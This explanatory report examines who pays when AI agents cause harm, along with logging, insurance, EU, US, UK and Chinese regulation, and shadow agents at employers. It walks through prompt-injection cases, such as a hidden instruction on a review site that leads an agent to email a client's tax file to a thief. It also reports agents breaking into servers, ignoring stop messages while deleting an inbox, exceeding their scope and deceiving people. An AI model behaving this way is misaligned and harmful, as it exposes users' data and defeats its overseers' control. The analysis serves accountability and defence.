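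The customer never agreed to anyone's terms. In the UK or the EU, the shop is the controller of her address, so data protection law gives her a good claim for the $2,000 and possibly for her distress. The shop has to pay unless it can prove it was in no way responsible. The provider is probably a processor, and she can claim against it only if it broke its own duties or ignored the shop's instructions. Each could be liable to her for the full amount, and they would then divide the cost between themselves.

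Her position in the United States is less certain. She would probably have to sue for negligence or invasion of privacy, and courts often don't regard a home address as private. A 2003 decision by New Hampshire's highest court could help her case. An information broker had sold a woman's workplace address to a man who then killed her, and the court held that such brokers must take reasonable care because stalking is a foreseeable risk. A lamp shop should also foresee that publishing a customer's address could put her in danger, even though it doesn't sell addresses.

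| Harm | Who claims against whom | Likely route | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 unwanted lamps | Supplier against shop | Contract | Whether the supplier must have noticed the mistake |
| 450 unwanted lamps | Shop against provider | Contract | Whether a court would enforce the $360 limit |
| 450 unwanted lamps | Shop against developer | Negligence | Whether the developer owed any duty to prevent a purely financial loss |
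| Published address | Customer against shop | Data protection law in the UK and EU; negligence or privacy law in the US | In the US, whether the shop had a legal duty to keep the address private |
| Published address | Customer against provider | Data protection law or negligence | Whether the provider broke a duty of its own |
| Published address | Customer against developer | Negligence | Whether she can prove that a fault in the model caused the reply |
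| Compensation paid to the customer | Shop against provider | Contract or data protection law | Whether the same $360 limit applies |

If the supplier accepts the return and the shop pays the customer's $2,000, the two mistakes cost $3,350. With the limit in force, the provider pays at most $360 and the shop pays at least $2,990. The developer probably pays nothing.

All of this assumes that the agent added the extra zero. If an employee typed 500, the shop has no claim against the provider. If a hidden instruction on the supplier's page changed the number, the supplier and whoever planted the instruction may each share the blame.

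## Who should bear the cost, and can an action be traced?

Several answers to who should pay when an agent causes harm sound fair, but they often conflict. The best arrangement is probably for whoever has the money to compensate the victim first, then pass the cost to the party that could most easily have prevented the harm. Identifying that party takes detailed records, which many agent systems don't keep. Insurance could make this arrangement affordable, but insurers are still deciding which losses to cover.

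### One hijacked errand

Suppose Maya works for a small accountancy firm whose AI agent can browse the web, read client files and send email. She asks it to find a hotel for a conference. A comment on a hotel review site contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it by emailing a client's tax file to a stranger. The stranger uses the file to steal $40,000 from the client and disappears. The firm has only $10,000 to spare, and it pays the agent's provider $30 a month.

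The thief ought to pay, but nobody can find them, so one alternative is to make whoever controlled the agent pay. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) defends a version of this based on the law of independent contractors. A customer who hires a builder usually isn't liable for how the builder works, because the customer chose only the goal. Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao argues that a general request doesn't authorise a payment of that size, so the companies behind the agent may be liable if they set no spending limit and required no confirmation. The man would bear more of the cost if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend.

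By this reasoning Maya shouldn't pay, because she only asked for a hotel. But it's much less clear how to divide the cost between her firm, which gave the agent access to client files, and the provider, which designed how the agent handles web pages. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law, points out that the company that trains a model, the company that runs it, the company that adds tools and the user all shape what an agent does. When so many parties have some control, the principle doesn't determine how much each should pay.

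Another answer is to charge whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed around 1970. Under a related test from the American judge Learned Hand, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If one errand in 20,000 leads to a $40,000 theft, the expected loss is $2 per errand. Checking every page of an errand for hidden text would take Maya ten minutes, or about $5 of her time. A scanner that costs the provider five cents per errand and stops 80% of hijacks would prevent $1.60 of the expected loss. Blocking access to client files during web errands would cost the firm almost nothing and prevent nearly all of it. The firm should therefore pay for the theft if the product has a setting to block that access, and otherwise the provider should.

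This principle is hard to apply to harm that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost. A firm that has to pay for every accident has a reason to use agents less often, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980, so *How to Count AIs* (2026) isn't quite right to argue that making the human pay in such cases deters nothing. Deterrence is also only one purpose of compensation, and the client has lost $40,000 whether or not a cheap precaution existed.

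A third approach is to take the money from whoever profited. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites work by the legal scholars Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan on unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it made unfairly at other people's expense. This approach could be effective against a provider that saved millions by leaving out a safeguard. It would do little for Maya's client, because the provider earned only $30 from the firm that month.

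The last principle is that an injured person should always be able to claim from someone with money. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for generative AI. A victim could recover all the compensation due from any one party that carelessly offered or used it, even if others were also at fault. The main objection is that this can be very unfair to the party with money. In the paper's example of a $100,000 injury, a rich defendant who is 1% at fault could have to pay $99,000 because the defendant who is 98% at fault has no money.

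| Principle | Who pays for the hijacked errand | What the client is likely to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The firm and the provider, in disputed shares | Part or all of the $40,000, depending on the firm's share |
| Cheapest prevention | The firm if it could have blocked access to client files, otherwise the provider | $10,000 from the firm, or $40,000 from the provider |
| Profit | The provider | About $30 |
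| Someone with money | The provider, if it was at all careless | $40,000 |

Much of this disagreement disappears if the law separates paying the victim from bearing the final cost. The provider could pay the client $40,000 and then recover what it can from the firm. If the firm could repay only $10,000, the provider would lose $30,000. That is unjust if the firm was mostly to blame, but a provider with 100,000 customers could cover the loss by charging each of them 30 cents, while the client has no way to spread it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a version in which every agent must have liability insurance, and the insurer pays the victim before seeking repayment from whoever was at fault.

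### Is there ever nobody to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. In Krook's account of the argument for agents, neither the developer nor the user can predict what the agent will do, and the agent isn't a person who can answer for its actions. Philosophers also describe a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that none of them seems responsible for it.

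The usual reply is that someone always chose to deploy the agent. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because agents have no intentions, responsibility belongs to the people or companies they act for. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that this principle "is not in serious dispute".

The reply is convincing about who should pay, but less so about who is to blame. A company that chooses to use an agent for its own benefit can fairly be asked to cover the cost of accidents, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Blame normally requires that someone should have acted differently. Maya's firm should have done so, because warnings about prompt injection were widespread and it still let one agent read client files, open unknown pages and send email. But if the firm and the provider had both taken sensible precautions and the attack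 had been of a completely new kind, it would be hard to blame either of them, though the client could still receive compensation.

An institution can also become a deployer by default. Some universities acquired an always-on agent because no administrator switched it off. In other cases, it may be impossible to find a deployer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent could keep running after its owner dies, or that its owner could hide behind anonymous shell companies.

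*How to Count AIs* suggests that the law might eventually require anyone who deploys a capable agent to do so through a registered company, which the paper calls an "A-corp". Victims would then have an identifiable company to sue. But the owner's liability would normally be limited, so victims could go unpaid if the company held little money. According to the paper, though, existing legal doctrines already make owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm.

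Ordinary people still seem to hold someone responsible when an agent acts on its own. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they also saw the AI as a cause. Adding a developer to the story made participants judge the human user less harshly.

### Blaming the nearest person

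The opposite danger is that too much blame falls on one person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whom people blame when they can't blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company offering the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

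One participant first assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was removed as an option, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, but the company's fell to 30%, even though the AI was its product.

How common this is depends on how the AI's share of the blame should be reassigned. Measured against a standard where the company absorbs all of it, jurors moved some to the victim or user in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). Measured against a standard where everyone's share grows in proportion, victims or users got too much in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The lower figure is probably the better measure of bias, because the higher one assumes that the company deserves all of the AI's blame. Even the lower figure counts shifts in only one direction, so it doesn't show that jurors favoured the company on average.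 The participants also decided alone, without hearing lawyers or other jurors.

Approval prompts make it easier to blame the user. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can ask users to approve actions the agent has already taken, which makes any harm look like the user's decision. Even approval given beforehand may be weak evidence that the user is responsible. If Maya had clicked "yes" to "Send 1 attachment?" after fifty harmless requests, she would have made the same mistake as most testers in Anthropic's approval experiment. It would be fair to blame her only if the screen showed what the agent was sending and to whom, and she had a realistic chance to notice the problem.

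### What a useful record contains

Dividing the cost fairly requires knowing what happened. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from how a customer configured it. Li describes a case in which an agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab, and it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Running the agent again may not help, because the same request can lead to different actions.

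| Record | What it could establish in Maya's case | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Maya asked only for a hotel | The provider may keep its own standing instructions secret |
| Page contents | The review site contained a hidden command | The attacker can edit the page later, so the agent has to save a copy when it reads it |
| Tool calls | The agent opened the tax file and emailed it | They show what the agent did but not why |
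| Approvals | Whether Maya agreed, and what was on her screen | Many logs may store only the click |
| Set-up | Which model, permissions and safeguards were active | The provider may have replaced the model since |

The companies that hold these records may be the ones a victim wants to sue. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers could respond to the threat of liability by discarding logs. Yao suggests that courts should be able to hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging, which would make deleting logs riskier for companies than keeping them.

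A log also has to be hard to alter. Each entry can include a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. The company could still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, so it should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company.

An investigator also needs proof of who authorised the agent and for what. Signed web requests can identify the agent's provider, but a delegated credential can also record who gave permission and what it covers. Maya's firm might sign a digital permission that allows its agent to spend up to $500 on a hotel by Friday. If the agent hands the booking to a travel company's agent, it could attach a narrower permission, such as $300 for one particular hotel. The hotel can check both signatures and refuse a request that exceeds either limit.

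This chain of permissions can still be read after the errand passes through several companies, but their logs may be harder to connect. Each company needs to use the same reference number for the errand and keep its records long enough for an investigation. Otherwise the hotel may be able to trace the booking to the travel company but not to Maya. A valid permission also doesn't prove that an action was legitimate. If the firm allowed its agent to send email, the agent's credentials would have been valid when it sent out the tax file.

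### Two proposals for tracing an agent

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose a system called BAID that ties each agent to a verified person. If Maya used it, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. Maya stores biometric data, such as a scan of her face, in the agent's settings. The agent checks it to make sure that nobody else is operating it.
2. She verifies her identity and registers both herself and the agent on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. The entry links the agent to her identity record and includes a code calculated from the agent's program.
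3. When her agent contacts a hotel's agent, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it is running the registered program without revealing private details. It also sends a credential that states what Maya has allowed it to do.
4. The hotel's agent checks both before it accepts the booking.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype in which these checks took milliseconds. But the privacy risks are high. Maya can't replace her face if someone steals the scan. The ledger doesn't have to show her name, but anyone who works out which record is hers could see which agents she has registered and what they are for. She might also be unable to erase this information.

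BAID wouldn't have prevented the hijack either. Maya was the real user, and the attacker changed what the program read without altering the program itself. BAID would prove that the agent was hers but not that a web page had misled it. A firm that looked only at this proof might blame Maya for the theft, so an employer's agent should be tied to the employer.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to measure how much each party contributed to the harm. Before anyone uses the agent, the companies list who is responsible for each component. The system then records every step the agent takes. If something goes wrong, investigators estimate each party's causal contribution:

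contribution = (probability of the harm as events happened) − (probability of the harm without that party's relevant decisions)

A party is responsible only if a reasonably informed company or person in its position should have foreseen the harm. Those parties share responsibility in proportion to their contributions. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the accountability gap but didn't.

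Suppose investigators replay Maya's errand 100 times with the saved page, and the agent sends the tax file 80 times. When they block access to client files, it never sends the file. When they instead turn on a stronger scanner that the provider had left out, it sends the file 20 times. The firm's contribution is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and the provider's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both could have foreseen the harm and no share is left for institutions, the firm owes about $22,860 of the $40,000 and the provider about $17,140.

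These numbers are less objective than they look, because they depend on what investigators compare the errand with. If they compared it with a world in which the provider had never offered the agent, its contribution would rise to 0.8 and the two would owe $20,000 each. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a causal contribution directly, though they report estimating it in early experiments while an agent was running. The formula also sets only the ratio between the parties' shares, so someone still has to decide how much to assign to institutions. It leaves out the thief because it covers only parties that helped build or run the system.

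Keeping the records puts the client's privacy at risk. To replay the errand, investigators need everything the agent read, which may include the client's tax file. Each company that keeps a full copy gives thieves another place to steal it from. The companies could reduce this risk by encrypting sensitive contents, limiting who can open them, and deleting them after a fixed period.

Detailed records would help Maya's client more than BAID would, because nobody doubts whose agent sent the file. BAID would be more useful to a hotel that received a fraudulent booking from an agent it couldn't identify.

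### What insurers will pay for

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many losses involving AI because they didn't mention it. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far, but that could change quickly if insurers added exclusions.

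Many insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance. According to Lyons, one of these forms excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include the models inside most agents. Trout and colleagues report that insurers such as W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms.

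The words "arising out of" could cause many disputes. If a plumber's AI agent books a visit and the plumber then floods the kitchen, an insurer might argue that the damage arose out of AI because the visit would not have happened without the agent. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

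Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) quotes the insurer QBE saying its policies still cover a conventional cyber incident even if AI helped cause it. Cases with no outside attacker are harder, such as when an agent exposes data using access its owner deliberately gave it. Some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent that was working as designed as a non-cyber loss.

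Maya's firm falls somewhere in between, since there was an attacker but the agent used its own permitted access. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes a dispute over whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access" under a cyber policy. The firm's claim could depend on how that term is interpreted.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues list policies of up to $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), as well as one for small businesses from HSB, part of Munich Re. They compared 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on 461 of the possible combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the risk in about 53% of these, excluded it in 20%, and were unclear in the rest. Much of the evidence came from marketing material,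 so the share they would actually pay for is probably lower.

Trout works for AIUC, which benefits if more companies buy such policies, but the paper's other authors include staff at QBE, Generali and the broker Aon. They say current coverage limits are a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest users of agents will need. They recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by a failure at a model developer, because three developers supply over 80% of the business market and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. If policies excluded these losses, victims of the most harmful disasters would be the least likely to find someone able to pay. Trout and colleagues suggest covering such disasters through a shared fund for developers or government support.

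For ordinary losses, insurers can encourage prevention by asking about an agent's set-up before they agree to cover it. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent should never have all three abilities in the "lethal trifecta". Under this rule, making important changes counts the same as sending data out. The agent at Maya's firm had all three abilities, so an insurer that had asked about its set-up could have refused to cover the firm until it kept client files away from the agent that searched for hotels.

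## What do governments require before harm occurs?

Governments require fairly little of an ordinary AI agent before it causes harm. The European Union has the most extensive binding rules, but the strictest won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments, while Singapore and the UK mostly offer guidance. Most binding AI rules in Europe and the US cover either very powerful models or sensitive uses such as hiring, so an assistant that shops, makes bookings and sends messages can fall outside most of them.

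### How the EU's AI Act applies to agents

The AI Act is binding law in every EU country, but it has no separate category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act applies to an agent through its model, its intended use and the organisation that deploys it.

A company that trains a general-purpose model must document it and give information to the companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could affect public safety or the EU market as a whole. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply. Under the code, these developers must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must test the model as part of an agent with tools, and hold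 it back if the risk is unacceptable. These rules suit cases like a model breaking into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, but have little to do with an agent that gives a seller's address to a stranger.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either part of regulated products or intended for use in one of eight areas, including hiring, education and the courts. The provider must manage the risks, build in automatic logs and a way for people to stop the system, and show that the system complies before selling it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that this classification depends on what an agent is for, not how it works. A simple agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a more powerful one that can spend its user's savings may not be.

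An organisation that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee it and normally keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before using such a system on them. People who use an agent privately have none of these duties.

Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people, including agents of every kind, must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If an agent texted a keyboard buyer in Paris "Yep, I'm here!", as Muse did in Toronto, its provider would probably break this rule unless something showed the buyer that software had written the message.

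### An agent with no fixed purpose

The same general-purpose agent can sort job applications and book holidays. If providers could avoid the high-risk rules by calling such an agent a general assistant, the rules would not cover many agents that make important decisions.

The European Commission tried to close this gap with draft guidelines in May 2026. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk under the draft unless its provider excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if other materials suggested such uses were feasible. Such guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and courts can disagree with it.

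Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. If the provider's website shows the agent ranking CVs, the provider probably has the high-risk duties, even if its terms exclude hiring. If the provider has consistently ruled out hiring, the employer has changed the agent's purpose and legally becomes its provider. The employer must then assess and document software that it didn't build. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must normally give the employer technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. An employer that ignores such a warning could have all of a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to meet them.

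*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents over several exchanges, reads the draft differently, arguing that a user can't change a system's intended purpose, so the duties stay with the maker of the general-purpose agent. It also suggests that the draft could make every general-purpose model the paper examined high-risk, because linked AI systems count as one system. This reading seems too broad, since the Act has separate rules for models and expressly covers deployers who change a system's purpose. The argument is much stronger when the provider knows about the high-risk use and encourages it.

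Even under the Commission's draft, a provider that carefully excludes high-risk uses can sell an agent for shopping and messages with no duty under the Act to keep logs or build in a stop button. Other laws still apply, such as the GDPR, which requires an organisation to assess the risks in writing before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. An employer that wanted to connect an agent to staff health records would almost certainly have to do this first.

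### The new European timetable

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in July that the changes were in force.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
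| August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The information about the December 2026 bans comes from the summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, the AI Office would supervise some systems whose provider also develops the underlying model under the provisional deal. OpenAI's dots fit that description. A start-up that rents its model would generally answer to a national regulator. Gardhouse and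 colleagues doubt that regulators have enough technical staff to supervise agents.

### The United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 binds federal agencies, not AI companies. It gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing advanced models (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The order expressly rejects mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

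The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. According to Greenberg Traurig, prosecutors must rely on existing laws. The directive may deter criminals, but it doesn't require businesses to take new precautions against their agents overreaching by accident.

Federal work on standards is more relevant to ordinary agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. It began by asking for comments rather than setting requirements. The requests covered agent security and a paper about how to identify agents and control what they can access. Pillsbury reports that NIST's AI centre, CAISI, also planned listening sessions with organisations in finance, health care and education. The National Law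 Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) suggests that this may become the most consequential federal initiative on autonomous AI. That is plausible because courts and insurers can use NIST standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care, even though the standards are usually voluntary.

The main voluntary commitments come from an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September. The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to several on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent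 board committee review its compliance.

According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity offer agents but are not among the six signatories.

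The White House's AI task force has also told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's forceful warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but this warning is not a legal penalty.

California has a binding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Large developers must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that wiped a small firm's database would fall far below that threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere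 in the United States and abroad.

### Bills before Congress

In December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though the June order rejected licensing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

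The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That could fill the gap the Hugging Face case exposed, where hacking law requires intent and nobody meant the models to break in. Because the draft focuses on advanced models, it would probably do less about a start-up that rents a model and gives its agent too much access.

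*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and incident reporting to the list of planned measures. The outline is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties, as one of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. Most of it would take effect 18 months after becoming law, so even a bill passed in January 2027 would change little before the summer of 2028.

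Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Liability rules apply only after harm, but a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to take precautions earlier.

### Singapore, China and the United Kingdom

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's tools and data before they start, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. They should then test the agent, introduce it gradually, monitor it, and tell users what it can do. The framework warns that people who approve requests all day may stop checking them, as Anthropic's testers did. Existing Singaporean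 laws, such as those on personal data, remain binding.

China relies more on binding rules for public AI services. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules can apply to an agent's provider, but they mainly cover what a system writes rather than the actions it takes in a user's account.

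Chinese authorities have also directly restricted one agent, OpenClaw, which is free and can control a person's files and applications. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that they had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing it on office computers. Around the same time, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses building on OpenClaw, so the restrictions targeted sensitive workplaces rather than agents in general.

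The UK has no general AI law, and its regulators apply existing law to agents. The National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to limit the damage with ordinary software rules, such as removing an agent's access to powerful tools while it reads email from strangers. This guidance is not binding, but the law requires organisations to protect personal data properly, and an organisation that ignored the guidance would find it harder to argue that it had done so. The Information Commissioner's Office takes the same approach in its January report on agents.

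The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance on agents in March 2026. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This is stricter than the English law of negligence, under which nobody can be vicariously liable for software. If a shop's agent misleads customers about refunds, the CMA can already fine the shop up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

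### New duties for agents, or existing law?

Gardhouse and colleagues think lawmakers need to change their approach soon because the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on sale. Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. With better models and oversight, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

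The losses were trivial, but the experiment shows that good results in one workplace may not carry over to another. It is a strong argument for monitoring agents in use, but a weaker one for a new law requiring it, because a newspaper that loses a PlayStation already has good reason to watch its agent more closely.

Supporters of agent-specific rules often want agents to identify themselves, keep logs and shut down reliably. The evidence for logs is good, since routine monitoring could have caught all 25 documented incidents in which an agent both overreached and deceived someone. A separate incident gives some support for a shutdown duty. An agent kept deleting the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab despite messages telling it to stop, and the director had to run to the computer to end it. Outside the high-risk categories, no general rule in the EU, the UK or the United States requires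 a provider to prevent either kind of incident.

People who prefer existing law can point to courts and tribunals that held Air Canada and Google responsible for their AI's false statements without an agent-specific law, though those rulings came after the harm. They can also point to the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which will soon cover software. The European Commission, as quoted in *EU AI Act FAQ*, considers the Act's definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", but a definition can cover an agent without giving its provider many duties.

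Opponents of new rules also argue that compliance costs favour large firms, and the GDPR offers some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies, as California does from the heavier duties in SB 53. However, a small provider's agent can leak a tax file as easily as a large provider's can.

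The worry about large firms is most convincing when applied to mandatory identification. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help a clinic or a library find out who is flooding its website, but it would also let Amazon block every rival's shopping agent. The EU's banking rules avoided this problem by requiring payment apps to identify themselves and banks to let them in. A law that required only identification would give the largest websites more control over which agents people can use.

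## How can employers set and enforce limits?

Employers can limit agents most reliably by controlling which business accounts, files, payment systems and other resources the agents can reach. Finding every agent that staff use is much harder, because an employee can install one in minutes or switch on one already in their browser. Written rules matter too, because technical controls can't cover everything people do on their own phones. Several employers banned particular agents in 2026, but there is little evidence of how well those bans worked.

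### Agents the employer doesn't know about

Shadow IT is software that staff use without their IT department's approval. Canale and Soulis argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) that agents will make it spread faster. An agent acts with its user's privileges and can write scripts, schedule jobs and install other tools, so one unapproved agent may leave behind several unapproved programs, some of which may also be agents.

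Canale and Soulis describe this growth with a simple model in which everyone at a firm uses agents, each person creates one unapproved tool every two months, and existing tools create new ones at a rate of 10% a month. If only 5% of the tools disappear each month, the total grows by 5% a month even if people stop creating them. If 15% disappear, the total settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee. These numbers are illustrative, and they know of no measurement of how often agents create other agents.

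In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, 82% reported discovering at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The 82% figure is widely repeated, including in the press release's headline, as the share of organisations that "have" unknown agents, but respondents were reporting past discoveries. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

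Many of these agents may have been useful tools that a team built without telling IT, rather than downloads that broke a rule, since they most often turned up in internal automation (51%) and on language model platforms (47%). An employer that searches carefully will discover more agents, so a discovery can be a sign of good oversight, although the Alliance sees a contradiction in the 68% of respondents who were confident that they could see their agents. It is more worrying that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, because without one, agents can keep their access long after a project ends.

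In another of the Alliance's surveys, for the security company Zenity, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended scope (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). In the same survey, 54% reported between 1 and 100 unapproved agents, and only 5% managed the adoption of agents centrally (Security Boulevard, *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue*, 2026). Zenity also sells products for controlling agents, so its survey has the same possible bias as Token's.

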